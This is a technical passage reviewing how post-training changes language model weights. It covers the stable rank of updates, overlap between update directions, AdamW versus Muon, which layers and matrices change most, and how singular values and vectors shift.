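- Wikipedia articles
- Python files
- Wikipedia articles with the words shuffled within each article, which preserves word frequencies but leaves little else to learn

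Each kind of text had the same number of tokens, about 1.75 million per pass for Qwen and 1.9 million for SmolLM2. Every run made three passes using AdamW with the same learning rate. Altaf repeated the first three kinds of run with a different random seed and a fresh sample of data. The table gives the stable ranks as fractions of full rank.

| Matrix | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Repeat | SmolLM2-360M | Repeat |
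|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update from instructions | 0.097 | 0.096 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Update from Wikipedia | 0.093 | 0.092 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Update from code | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| Update from shuffled words | 0.042 | – | 0.009 | – |
| Pretrained weights | 0.178 | – | 0.140 | – |
| Noise | 0.436 | – | 0.354 | – |

In Qwen, the updates from training on instructions, Wikipedia and code are almost indistinguishable. Their stable ranks differ by less than 0.005, and the 95% interval for each difference includes zero. The other measures also agree closely; the entropy effective rank, for example, is 0.816 for instructions, 0.810 for Wikipedia and 0.817 for code.

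In SmolLM2, the kind of training text does affect how concentrated the update is. The three updates differ only slightly in stable rank, but repeating a run changed its stable rank by at most 0.0003, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The instruction update falls between the Wikipedia and code updates, so instruction tuning stays within the range of ordinary text.

The runs were matched by token count, but the code runs took only about 700 steps, compared with 1,840 for instructions, because Python files are long and fill each training sequence. Altaf therefore repeated the code training for about as many steps as the instruction training, which required 2.5 to 2.7 times as many code tokens. The stable rank rose to 0.114 in Qwen and 0.042 in SmolLM2, further from the values for instructions. The shorter code runs therefore did not cause the difference in SmolLM2, and may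 have hidden one in Qwen.

The one remaining mismatch is that the instruction runs learned only from the answers, while the others learned from every token. This could have hidden a small effect of instruction tuning or created one.

### Similar shapes, different directions

The stable rank carries no information about directions, so Altaf also compared the 16 strongest output directions of each update. If the columns of U_A and U_B are these directions for updates A and B, the overlap is

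‖U_AᵀU_B‖_F² / 16

The overlap is 1 if the two sets span the same 16-dimensional subspace and 0 if their spans are perpendicular. For random 16-dimensional subspaces of an m-dimensional space, its expected value is 16/m, which averages 0.04 across Qwen's matrices and 0.02 across SmolLM2's.

| Pair of updates | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, two runs | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Wikipedia, two runs | 0.30 | 0.49 |
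| Code, two runs | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Instructions and Wikipedia | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Instructions and code | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Wikipedia and code | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Wikipedia and shuffled words | 0.21 | 0.18 |

The training data affects which directions are strongest. In SmolLM2, the strongest directions from two instruction runs overlap about four times as much as those from an instruction run and a Wikipedia run. But runs on different data still overlap four to six times as much as random subspaces, so some of the strongest directions seem to be common to any further training of the same model.

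The strongest directions from repeated runs overlap by only a quarter to a half, so many of them must depend on the particular sample of data or the order in which the model saw it. The singular vectors are probably a better place to look for a trace of chat training than the singular values, though these overlaps show only that the directions differ, not what they do.

### Real and half-swapped preferences

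Altaf ran a stricter test on preference training. One run trained the instruction-tuned Qwen model with DPO on 10,000 pairs of answers. A control run used the same prompts, answers and number of steps, but swapped the better and worse labels in a random half of the pairs so that there was no consistent preference to learn.

On about 190 new pairs, the DPO model favoured the better answer 65% of the time, a second DPO run 74%, and the control 51%, which is at chance.

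However, learning real preferences made almost no difference to the singular values or leading output directions of the updates. The stable ranks were 0.053 and 0.054 for the two DPO runs and 0.055 for the control, and all three updates had a Frobenius norm of 1.37. The leading output directions of the first DPO update overlapped with those of the control by 0.27, almost as much as with those of the second DPO run (0.28).

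This is good evidence that you can't tell from the shape of a DPO update whether the model has learned a preference. The evidence from the directions is weaker, partly because half of the control's pairs kept their correct labels, so both runs trained on those pairs with the same labels. The overlap also ignores sign, so an update and its exact opposite would have an overlap of 1. At the start of DPO training, swapping a pair's labels exactly reverses its gradient, so the two runs could have used many of the same directions while moving along them differently. These models also learned only a modest preference, and stronger preference training might leave a clearer mark.

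DPO produced a more concentrated update than instruction tuning, 0.053 compared with 0.097. But the DPO run used a quarter of the learning rate and fewer than a third of the steps, so the training method may not be the cause.

### The most concentrated update came from scrambled text

Training on shuffled words gave the most concentrated update in both models, with 9% of the energy in the strongest channel in Qwen and 21% in SmolLM2. This held in every quarter of the network. A concentrated update therefore does not necessarily mean that the model learned something precise and targeted.

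Altaf tested whether the update mainly made frequent words more likely, which is nearly all a model can learn from scrambled text. In the last third of Qwen's layers, the strongest output direction of the feed-forward update did favour frequent tokens, with an average correlation of 0.33. But the correlation was 0.25 for instructions and 0.19 for code, so this effect is not unique to scrambled text. The result remains unexplained, and Altaf did not repeat these runs with a second seed.

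Altaf's experiments make it hard to argue that a concentrated update is evidence of instruction tuning or successful preference learning, but they don't rule out a distinctive shape in other conditions. Altaf, working alone, trained two models with at most half a billion parameters on about five million tokens each, counting repeats, and tested DPO on only one of them. Commercial chat training is far larger and might produce a distinctive shape that these runs were too short to show. Paul (2026), whose work Altaf reviews, uses stable rank together with other features of LoRA updates to tell training objectives apart, so a combination of measures may carry information that stable rank alone lacks.

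### Longer training and the learning rate

The amount of training may explain more than the subject of the training text does. In Altaf's code runs, training for about two and a half times as many steps raised the stable rank by more than a fifth in both models. Biderman and colleagues also found that rank rose as training continued, using a much larger model and a different measure of rank. In both cases the longer runs used more data as well as more steps, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

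Ryu and colleagues have some indirect evidence for the same trend. When they kept only the eight strongest channels of each RoBERTa update, performance fell by more than six points on two tasks and by 0.4 to 4.4 points on the other six. Those two tasks had taken about 37 times as long to train as the others, and the team suspected that the updates for these tasks were much larger. But the length of training does not determine the shape, since about 1,900 steps on shuffled words gave Qwen a far more concentrated update than 680 steps on code.

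The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, has a less straightforward effect. In *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA updates with 16 channels on mathematics problems, using eight Llama and Qwen models and four learning rates from 0.000005 to 0.005. They measured the updates' entropy effective rank, which is computed here from energy shares and can range from 1 to 16.

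With SFT, the effective rank fell during training at the smallest and largest learning rates. At the two middle rates, it began to rise after about 25 steps. These two rates also gave the best results in the models that benefited from SFT. With RL, the effective rank fell at all four rates.

They explain this with a simplified mathematical model in which two effects compete. Learning a consistent pattern concentrates energy in the directions that respond most strongly, in proportion to the learning rate, while random variation between batches spreads energy more evenly, in proportion to the square of the learning rate. The first effect dominates at a low rate, and the second can catch up at a moderate rate. It isn't obvious from these two effects alone why the effective rank should fall again at the highest rate. The experiment also doesn't show what the long tail of an unrestricted update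 looks like, because LoRA had already limited each update to 16 channels.

### AdamW and Muon

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, should also matter. Altaf used AdamW, a variant of Adam, in every run, and suggests comparing updates from other optimisers in future work.

It is reasonable to expect AdamW to produce a few strong channels. For each token, the gradient of a weight matrix is a single channel, formed from the input to the matrix and the error at its output. If the inputs for many tokens share a component, their channels reinforce one another. Altaf cites earlier findings that such gradients have approximately low rank and that training moves mostly within a small subspace, but does not test whether this causes the concentration.

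Muon, a newer optimiser, counteracts this at every step. Adam adjusts the step size separately for each entry of a matrix, whereas Muon takes a running sum of the gradients, M = UΣVᵀ, and replaces it with approximately UVᵀ, so that all channels of the step have nearly equal strength (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026, *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*). If M had one singular value of 10 and 999 equal to 1, as in the previous section's example, Muon would raise the stable rank from 11 to nearly 1,000.

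Measurements of single steps support this. *Rank-Efficient LoRA via Joint Tangent-Space Optimization under Isotropic Curvature* (2026) compares AdamW and Muon on LoRA updates with 128 channels. A single AdamW step has a high rank by a simple count but a low stable rank and a low entropy rank, much like a complete fine-tuning update. The singular values of Muon's steps are more evenly spread. *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026) describes AdamW as building up a matrix over many low-rank steps and Muon as writing a full-rank matrix in one step.

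The complete update could still be highly concentrated even if every step was flat. If one channel pointed the same way in 1,600 successive steps of strength 1, it would reach a strength of 1,600. Channels that changed direction at random would mostly cancel and grow only with the square root of the number of steps, to somewhere in the tens. Only measuring complete updates can show how concentrated they are.

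Most measurements of accumulated changes come from pretraining. Qu and colleagues pretrained two language models with 561 million parameters on about 11 billion tokens, one with each optimiser. The query, key and value matrices kept a notably higher stable rank with Muon. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) reports that AdamW sharply reduced the stable rank of a small language model's weights while Muon preserved it. AdamW did not cause this drop in a vision model of matched size, so the optimiser's effect seems to depend on the data or the architecture.

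The closest evidence on fine-tuning comes from image models. In *When Muon Meets Task Interference*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on several tasks. They estimated how much each channel of one task's update disturbed the model's outputs on other tasks. The strongest 10% of channels accounted for 63.5% of the disturbance with AdamW and 29.0% with Muon. This is consistent with Muon producing a flatter update, but it doesn't measure the spectrum, because the disturbance depends on the channels' directions as well as their strength.

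The evidence that Muon flattens the update from chat training is therefore thin. A direct test would be to train one base model into a chat model with each optimiser, on the same data, and compare the spectra of the full updates. This test may matter more if developers adopt Muon for post-training, though results so far are mixed. Qu and colleagues found that fully fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on mathematics gave an accuracy of 57.4% with Muon and 61.7% with Adam, and they attribute the gap to switching optimisers after pretraining. But in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) found that Muon gave a slightly lower validation loss than AdamW on all four of their datasets and preserved more of the model's general ability to follow instructions.

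## Which layers and modules take most of the change?

Late layers tend to change most in size, but training them alone usually improves a model least. The rank of the update varies much more between types of matrix than between depths. These answers differ because "most of the change" can mean at least four things:

- **Absolute size:** the Frobenius norm of the update.
- **Relative size:** that norm divided by the norm of the starting weights.
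- **Number of directions:** how many channels the update uses, for example by its stable rank.
- **Effect on behaviour:** how much performance changes if someone removes part of the update after training, or freezes part of the model during training.

Measuring updates by absolute size favours large matrices. A gate matrix in Qwen2.5-0.5B has 38 times as many entries as a key matrix, so if training moved every entry by the same amount, the gate update would have 38 times the energy and about six times the norm. The two updates could still be equal in size relative to the original weights. Removing a layer's update can also give a different result from freezing the layer during training, since the other layers can learn to compensate for a frozen layer but not for an update deleted after training.

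### Attention and feed-forward matrices

The table shows the average stable rank of Altaf's instruction-tuning updates for each type of matrix, as a fraction of full rank. The ratio is the noise value divided by the update's value, so a higher ratio means a more concentrated update.

| Matrix | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Noise | Ratio | SmolLM2-360M | Noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.032 | 0.252 | 7.9 | 0.017 | 0.251 | 15 |
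| Key | 0.064 | 0.536 | 8.4 | 0.045 | 0.407 | 9 |
| Value | 0.251 | 0.535 | 2.1 | 0.032 | 0.407 | 13 |
| Output | 0.057 | 0.251 | 4.4 | 0.010 | 0.251 | 25 |
| Gate | 0.064 | 0.492 | 7.7 | 0.021 | 0.387 | 18 |
| Up | 0.072 | 0.492 | 6.8 | 0.020 | 0.386 | 19 |
| Down | 0.139 | 0.493 | 3.5 | 0.028 | 0.387 | 14 |

In Qwen, the query, key and gate updates are about eight times as concentrated as noise, while the value update is only about twice as concentrated. The output and gate updates have similar stable ranks, but the gate update's stable rank is much further from that of a noise matrix of the same shape.

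The modules rank very differently in SmolLM2 than in Qwen. The key update is the closest to noise in SmolLM2 but the furthest from it in Qwen. The output update is the most concentrated in SmolLM2, though it is one of the less concentrated in Qwen. Two small models with such different rankings don't support a general rule about which module's update is the most concentrated. The output matrix also stands out in reasoning models, where He and Cao found unusual scaling of its singular values.

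In Qwen, the value update has the highest stable rank as a fraction of full rank, but the matrix has only 128 channels, so its stable rank is about 32. The down update has a stable rank of about 125, the gate update 57 and the key update 8. Measured by the number of directions, the down matrix therefore takes most of the change.

Chat training doesn't seem to cause the pattern. When Altaf trained Qwen on Wikipedia, the query update had a stable rank of 0.031 and the value update 0.227, close to the results from training on instructions. Part of the pattern may come from the pretrained weights, in which the value matrices also have the highest stable rank (0.453) and the query matrices the lowest (0.058). But the match is loose. The up weights have a much higher stable rank than the gate weights (0.242 and 0.071), yet their updates have nearly equal stable ranks.

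### Early, middle and late layers

Stable rank varies much less with depth than with module type. The average stable ranks of Altaf's instruction-tuning updates, from the first quarter of the network to the last, are 0.094, 0.099, 0.103 and 0.091 in Qwen, and 0.023, 0.027, 0.029 and 0.021 in SmolLM2. The noise value is the same at every depth because every layer has matrices of the same shapes. Stable rank is slightly lower at the two ends of the network, but the highest and lowest quarters differ by only 13% in Qwen and 38% in SmolLM2, while Qwen's value and query updates differ almost eightfold. Updates from training on Wikipedia and code also have higher stable ranks in the middle of the network than at the ends.

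The size of the update varies more with depth. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned several open models and measured the combined norm of the changes to each layer's four attention matrices. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, this norm was about 0.05 in the early layers, rose steadily after the midpoint and exceeded 0.10 in the last layer. They suggest that the training signal weakens as it passes back through the network from the output. This may not fully explain the rise, because optimisers such as Adam largely cancel differences in gradient size. Part of the rise could also reflect larger weights in the late layers, since the reported norms are absolute.

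*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in a much larger set of experiments. On average, the weight change grew towards the upper layers across 1,070 models trained from 12 base models, each with about 7 billion parameters. The ten training datasets covered general instructions, code, mathematics and older language tasks.

Across models, however, weight change correlated most strongly with accuracy gain about 60% of the way up the network, and the models that improved most were not those whose upper layers had changed most. This correlation doesn't show that changes in the middle layers caused the gains, but it suggests that the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance.

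### Embeddings, normalisation weights and the output head

Outside these seven matrices, a model also has embeddings, normalisation weights that rescale the hidden state, and an output head that turns the final hidden state into a score for each possible next token. In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) counted the entries that changed by more than 0.00001 in models with 7 billion parameters. After both SFT and RL, most of the changes were in the intermediate layers, and the embeddings and normalisation weights barely changed. The output head changed substantially in SFT but not in RL. RL also leaves far more weights unchanged overall than SFT does.

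"Intermediate" here seems to mean every layer between the embeddings and the output head, because Wu, Li and colleagues found that RL changed these layers by fairly similar amounts. The result therefore isn't evidence that the middle of the network changes most. They also counted changed entries, whereas Zhao and Harada's teams measured norms, so the results can't be compared directly.

Rounding could explain part of the result for normalisation weights. These weights usually start at 1, where bf16 rounds away changes smaller than about 0.002 to 0.004. Much smaller changes survive rounding in a typical matrix entry. The result for embeddings doesn't hold for every model. Post-training changed the embeddings of Qwen3-0.6B by 13%, about as much as its other matrices. Small models often use one matrix as both embeddings and output head, so training that changes the head also changes the embeddings.

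*Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* compares post-trained models with their bases in eight configurations from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 families. Post-training changed every one of the 291 to 339 weight arrays in each model. An array counts as changed if even one entry differs, so nearly all normalisation weights could still have stayed the same. The average cosine similarity between matching blocks of weights was above 0.99, and their relative difference was below 13%.

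Those two figures measure almost the same thing, because a 13% difference between two blocks of equal norm implies a cosine similarity of about 0.992. The paper concludes that post-training preserves the geometry of the blocks, but by this measure a random change of the same size would preserve it equally well. Altaf's random updates to Qwen3-0.6B, which ruined the model's accuracy on GSM8K, also left a cosine similarity of about 0.99.

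The paper also describes a program that saves memory by sharing blocks between versions of a model, and its results suggest that small differences matter. The models kept at least 94% of their original quality in only five of the eight configurations.

Qwen2.5-Coder was an exception, with a similarity of only about 0.64. That is still far too high for unrelated networks and is closer to Altaf's results for heavily retrained models, although the paper calls Qwen2.5-Coder independently trained.

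### Training only part of the network

Training some layers and freezing the rest tests more directly which layers matter. *DiaBlo* (2025), which proposes training only blocks along the diagonal of each weight matrix, includes such a test on Llama 3 8B. GSM8K accuracy was 60.7% when only the first quarter of the layers was trained, 58.9% for the second quarter, 40.5% for the third and 31.6% for the last.

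Preference training also works better near the input than near the output. In *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025), training only the bottom layer of Llama 3.1 8B gave a win rate of 14.9% on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. Training only the top layer gave 4.0%. Training three layers instead of one gave 16.4% at the bottom and 4.1% at the top. The experiment didn't test the middle layers, which might have done better still.

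Zhao and colleagues found the best results when they trained layers beyond the first fifth of the model. They divided OLMo 2 models into five segments by depth and trained LoRA updates in selected segments, keeping the number of trainable parameters roughly constant. In the 7-billion-parameter model, training only the second segment from the input gave 37.5% on GSM8K, compared with 28% for all layers. In the 13-billion-parameter model, training the middle three segments together gave the best result, 30%, compared with 27% for all layers and 22% for the segment nearest the input.

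They also divided the larger model into ten segments and tested it on ToxiGen, a dataset about toxic language. Accuracy rose from 45.0% for the first segment to 47.7% for the fifth, then fell to 38.2% for the last.

In these experiments, the earliest layers did best in Llama 3 8B but poorly in OLMo 2 13B. The models and training methods both differed, so it isn't clear which caused the discrepancy. In all three papers, however, training only the last layers worked badly. One likely reason is that changing the last layers affects only the final steps of the computation, while changing an early layer affects the input to every later layer.

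Freezing layers gives a similar result. In *Understanding Layer Significance in LLM Alignment*, Shi, Lu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with LoRA and used GPT-4o to grade its responses to MT-Bench, a set of conversation prompts. The model scored 3.98 when they trained all the matrices, 3.71 when they froze a group at the start of the network, and 3.99 when they froze an equal number at the end. The last layers may change a lot when trained, but this model scored just as well without those changes.

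Zhao and colleagues also swapped groups of layers between finished base and SFT models. In OLMo 2 13B, this changed accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points, too little to rank the layers. Their comparison of the released 1-billion-parameter models is doubtful because it appears to use the main release of the base model, which Altaf found to be unrelated to the SFT model.

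### Ranking individual matrices

Whole layers may be too coarse a unit, so Shi and colleagues also ranked individual matrices. They first fine-tune the model until its loss levels off, then freeze both the original weights and the update. Next, they multiply the update to each matrix by a factor between 0 and 1:

Wᵢ = W₀,ᵢ + σ(sᵢ)ΔWᵢ

Here i labels the matrix, and the sigmoid function σ turns each sᵢ into a factor between 0 and 1. They train only the sᵢ, again to reduce the loss. A matrix with a high sᵢ is important because the model does better with its update than without it.

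They applied this to Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B with three instruction datasets, each time labelling the top 75% of matrices as important. Between datasets, the Jaccard similarity of the selections, which is the number of matrices in both sets divided by the number in at least one, ranged from 0.89 to 0.93.

Two random selections of 75% would have a similarity of about 0.60, so 0.90 is less impressive than it sounds, though still well above chance. At 0.90, two selections share about 84% of their least important quarter, compared with 25% for random selections. Repeating the procedure on the same dataset with a different random seed gave 0.91 to 0.92, so changing the dataset lowered the similarity only slightly more than changing the seed. The similarity between the two architectures was lower, at 0.70.

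Freezing the least important quarter raised Llama 2 7B's MT-Bench score from 3.98 to 4.15, while freezing random matrices lowered it to between 3.89 and 3.96. The gain may not be reliable, because Shi and colleagues report a score of 4.33 for what appears to be the same setup in another comparison, and the difference between their two scores is as large as the gain.

Training only the top 30% of Mistral 7B's matrices gave a score of 4.75, compared with 4.68 for training all of them. A model can therefore learn to converse about as well with most of its matrices frozen, even though unrestricted training changes nearly all of them.

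Shi and colleagues also compared types of matrix in Llama 2 7B. Training only the feed-forward matrices gave an MT-Bench score of 3.41, close to the 3.45 from training all matrices, while training only the attention matrices gave 3.31. The difference is small, and the LoRA updates to the feed-forward matrices had more trainable parameters because those matrices are larger.

### Changing signals inside the model

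In *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026) trained LoRA updates for the query, key and value matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B on Chinese instructions, English instructions, code and dialogue. To find the important parts of the trained model, they altered the output of one attention or feed-forward block at a time and measured the change in the probability of the model's most likely next token.

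The feed-forward blocks accounted for 58.4% of the total effect and attention for 41.6%, although the feed-forward weights had not changed. These blocks pass on and transform the changes that begin in attention. When Zuo and colleagues instead removed the LoRA update from one type of attention matrix at a time, the value update accounted for about 46% of the effect, and the query and key updates for about 27% each. In Altaf's full fine-tuning of the same base model, the value update was also the closest to noise. We can't tell from one model whether the two results are connected.

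The most important layers depended on the task. For each of four datasets, Zuo and colleagues selected the top seven of the model's 24 layers. The average Jaccard similarity between these sets was 0.395, compared with about 0.18 for random selections. Only the first three layers were in all four sets. The code model relied more on middle layers, while the selection for Chinese instructions included two late ones.

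This seems to contradict Shi and colleagues, who found nearly the same important matrices for every dataset. The raw similarities aren't comparable, because selections of 75% overlap much more by chance than selections of seven layers out of 24. But a gap remains after allowing for this. The data may explain some of this gap, since Shi and colleagues used only general instruction datasets. Random variation may explain more. In a related test on a 3-billion-parameter model, Zuo and colleagues repeated the selection with different samples of 30 inputs, and the similarity was only 0.65.

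Their scores may also partly reflect what each layer already did before fine-tuning. Layer scores from the base model alone correlated at 0.63 to 0.89 with the scores after training. A layer can therefore rank highly because the base model depends on it, even if its update matters little.

In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) studied preference training with activation patching, copying the hidden activations of a DPO model into its base model one layer at a time and measuring the effect on the likelihood of preferred answers. A narrow range of middle layers had most of the effect. The experiment covers only one pair of models. Also, the activations at a middle layer carry the effects of weight changes in all earlier layers, so the layers with the largest effect may not be the ones whose weights changed most in training.

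A small controlled experiment also suggests that patching is an unreliable guide to where training works best. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) trained a six-layer model with 31 million parameters on artificial facts, then fine-tuned it to change some of them. Patching pointed to the first attention block and the middle feed-forward blocks, but fine-tuning the last layers changed the facts equally well and did less damage to the model's other knowledge. The last layers were therefore a good place to train for this task, unlike in the mathematics tests.

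### The rank depends on which layers can change

Iofinova and Alistarh also found that the rank of a layer's update depends on whether other layers can change. They counted how many of 256 channels were needed to capture 95% of each update. Changing one fact took fewer than 40 channels when all six layers were trainable. For comparison, a random 256 × 256 matrix would need about 156 if the 95% refers to energy. Training fewer layers raised the number of channels by up to 27%, as one might expect if the same change had to fit into fewer layers.

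Larger edits had the opposite result. Updates that changed ten facts, or replaced all the answers to one type of question, had much higher ranks, and restricting training to fewer layers lowered the rank, in some cases to a tenth of its previous value. The researchers suspect that training more layers produces diffuse changes that may slightly overfit the unrelated facts in the training data.

Training only the attention or feed-forward matrices of one layer could be enough to change ten facts, so the extra directions weren't necessary. A high-rank update in one layer may therefore reflect how freely the whole network could change as well as what that layer had to learn. If chat models behave like this small one, the rank measured after full fine-tuning will often overstate the rank the task requires.

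The measured rank was also a poor guide to choosing a LoRA rank. Changing the facts generally required training several layers when the LoRA updates had 32 channels, but not when they had 64 or more.

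## Does post-training rescale the pretrained singular values or rotate the singular vectors?

Most of a typical update mixes the pretrained singular directions with one another or adds components outside them, and very little of it rescales them. In most released models, the singular values of the full weights change by less than 2% of the largest one. The clearest exceptions are some heavily distilled reasoning models, trained on long solutions written by a stronger model, in which some matrices grow or shrink almost uniformly. These results are less informative than they seem, because a random update would also barely change the singular values and would rotate many of the singular vectors.

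### The update in the pretrained frame

Qi and colleagues write each update in the coordinates of the matrix it modifies. With W₀ = U₀Σ₀V₀ᵀ, they compute

P = U₀ᵀ ΔW V₀

The entry P_ij = uᵢᵀ ΔW vⱼ is the amount that the update sends from input direction j to output direction i. In these coordinates the base matrix is just Σ₀, which connects each input direction only to the output direction with the same number. The update then splits into three parts:

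- The **diagonal part**, U₀ diag(P) V₀ᵀ, strengthens or weakens the existing channels.
- The **off-diagonal part**, U₀ (P − diag(P)) V₀ᵀ, connects the input direction of one channel to the output direction of another.
- The **out-of-frame part**, ΔW − U₀PV₀ᵀ, is whatever the pretrained singular vectors can't express.

The three parts are perpendicular to one another, so their energies add up to the energy of the update.

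Only updates to rectangular matrices can have an out-of-frame part, because the singular vectors of a square matrix span the whole input and output spaces. In the gate matrix of Qwen2.5-0.5B, this part covers the 3,968 output dimensions that the base matrix cannot reach. The down matrix has the opposite shape, so an update to it can act on input directions that the base matrix maps to zero.

In the 2 × 2 example from the first section, the pretrained singular vectors are the coordinate axes, so P equals ΔW. The diagonal entries, −0.08 and −0.04, hold 2% of the energy, and the off-diagonal entries hold 98%. The diagonal part is nonzero even though the singular values didn't change, because it cancels the 3.8% increase in both singular values that the off-diagonal part would cause alone. This discrepancy between the diagonal part and the change in the singular values shrinks with the square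 of the update's size, so it matters mainly for large updates.

### How a small update moves singular values and vectors

Suppose the update is small, and write the new singular vectors as U₁ = U₀(I + A) and V₁ = V₀(I + B). The entries of A and B are small rotation angles in radians. The new vectors must remain perpendicular and of unit length, which requires A_ji = −A_ij and B_ji = −B_ij. Leaving aside the out-of-frame part and dropping products of small quantities gives

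Σ₀ + P = (I + A)(Σ₀ + dΣ)(I + B)ᵀ ≈ Σ₀ + dΣ + AΣ₀ − Σ₀B

A and B have zeros on their diagonals, so the diagonal entries of this equation give the change in each singular value:

dσᵢ = P_ii

Each pair of channels i and j gives two more equations:

P_ij = σⱼA_ij − σᵢB_ij

P_ji = −σᵢA_ij + σⱼB_ij

Adding and subtracting them gives the sum and the difference of the left and right rotations:

A_ij + B_ij = (P_ij + P_ji) / (σⱼ − σᵢ)

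A_ij − B_ij = (P_ij − P_ji) / (σᵢ + σⱼ)

The first denominator is the gap between the two singular values, and the second is their sum. When the singular values are close, the gap is tiny and the singular vectors can rotate a long way, but the left and right vectors rotate by nearly the same angle.

This example applies an update with P₁₂ = 0.004 and P₂₁ = 0 to two different pairs of singular values. The table omits signs.

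| Singular values | Sum of rotations (radians) | Difference (radians) | Left rotation | Right rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 and 0.99 | 0.400 | 0.002 | about 11° | about 11° |
| 1.00 and 0.50 | 0.008 | 0.0027 | 0.15° | 0.31° |

The same tiny update rotates the singular vectors dozens of times further in the first case than in the second. The singular values hardly change in either case. Even in the first, an exact calculation gives a change of only about 0.0004.

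A large rotation shared by the left and right singular vectors therefore doesn't necessarily change the matrix much. If two singular values were exactly equal, rotating their left and right pairs of singular vectors by the same angle, however large, would leave the matrix unchanged. But rotating only the left vectors by 11° would change the matrix by about 19% of its norm.

The singular values of a language model's weight matrices are normally close together. If a matrix has 4,096 singular values, they all lie between zero and the largest, so the average gap between neighboring values is at most 0.024% of the largest.

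### Near-uniform scaling of the singular values

He and Cao decomposed the full weights of four base models and of an instruct and a reasoning version of each. They sorted the singular values of each matrix by size and divided each post-trained value by the base value in the same position. The ratios were nearly constant across the spectrum, which indicates that post-training largely preserved its shape. The table gives the average ratios over the largest 90% of singular values in all layers.

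| Base model | Version | Output matrix | Other six matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Instruct | 0.904 | 0.902–0.908 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Reasoning | 1.355 | 0.951–0.972 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Instruct | 0.906 | 0.902–0.910 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reasoning | 1.380 | 0.974–0.985 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruct | 0.998 | 0.995–0.996 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reasoning | 1.411 | 0.990–1.004 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruct | 0.999 | 0.999 |
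| Qwen2.5-14B | Reasoning | 1.395 | 0.986–0.994 |

The standard deviation of the ratios was below 0.02 for every type of matrix. For comparison, He and Cao divided the singular values of the general Qwen2.5-1.5B base model by those of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. These ratios averaged between 0.63 and 0.73, with standard deviations up to 0.17.

They interpret the scaling as a kind of temperature control. For example, multiplying both the query and key matrices by 0.90 multiplies the attention scores by about 0.81, which spreads attention more evenly over the preceding tokens.

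Weight decay is a more mundane possible explanation. AdamW multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. Alone, this would shrink all singular values by the same factor and leave the singular vectors unchanged. With λ = 0.1 and an average learning rate of 0.00001, about 4,000 steps would give a factor of 0.996, close to that of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A factor of 0.90 would take about 105,000 steps, so weight decay explains the Qwen2.5-Math models only if their training was unusually long or used a much higher learning rate. It can't explain the output matrices of the reasoning models, which grew.

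### How far individual singular values move

Qi and colleagues compared the singular values before and after each stage of their 12 training chains. The cosine similarity between the two lists was always at least 0.9999. Uniform scaling doesn't affect this measure, since a list of numbers and 1.4 times the same list have a cosine of exactly 1. Their stricter test, which detects scaling, was the largest shift in any singular value. The table gives this shift as a share of each matrix's largest singular value, averaged over all the matrices in a model.

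| Training | Relative update size | Average largest shift |
|---|---|---|
| DPO or RL after SFT, 12 updates | 0.03–0.7% | 0.01–0.03% |
| RL from a base model, four updates | 0.1–0.5% | 0.01–0.02% |
| Light SFT, five models | 0.6–3.8% | 0.04–0.25% |
| SFT of OLMo 2 7B | 7.3% | 0.6% |
| SFT of MiMo 7B | 18.9% | 1.6% |
| SFT of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on DeepSeek-R1 answers | 19.2% | 7.9% |
| SFT of OLMo 3 7B Think | 24.8% | 5.1% |
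| SFT of Qwen3 8B (Klear-Reasoner) | 29.0% | 8.6% |

The small size of the updates explains much of this stability. By Weyl's inequality, a random update of 29% can shift any singular value in the square matrices of Qwen3 8B by at most roughly 12% of the largest singular value. For the OLMo 2 update, the limit is 2.7%. The actual shifts are below these limits.

The table omits three updates that may involve the wrong parent model. Two are RL updates and one is an SFT update, but all three have relative sizes of 8.1–8.4% and an average largest shift of 1.29%. No other RL update from a base model exceeds 0.5%. Qi and colleagues list the starting point for two of the three as Qwen3-14B, which is the name of the released chat model. The base model is called Qwen3-14B-Base. If the listed parents are wrong, the measured differences would include all of Qwen's chat training, which would explain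 why they are so large and so similar.

### The output matrix in reasoning models

The 36–41% growth in the output matrices is compatible with an average shift of at most 8.6% in the largest singular value, because the average covers seven matrix types and only the output matrices change that much. Both studies tested the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. For this model, He and Cao's scaling factors imply that the largest singular value shifts by 35.5% in the output matrices and by 2.8–4.9% in the other six types, which gives an average of 7.8% and a standard deviation of 11.3 percentage points. Qi and colleagues measured nearly the same values, 7.9% and 11.5 points.

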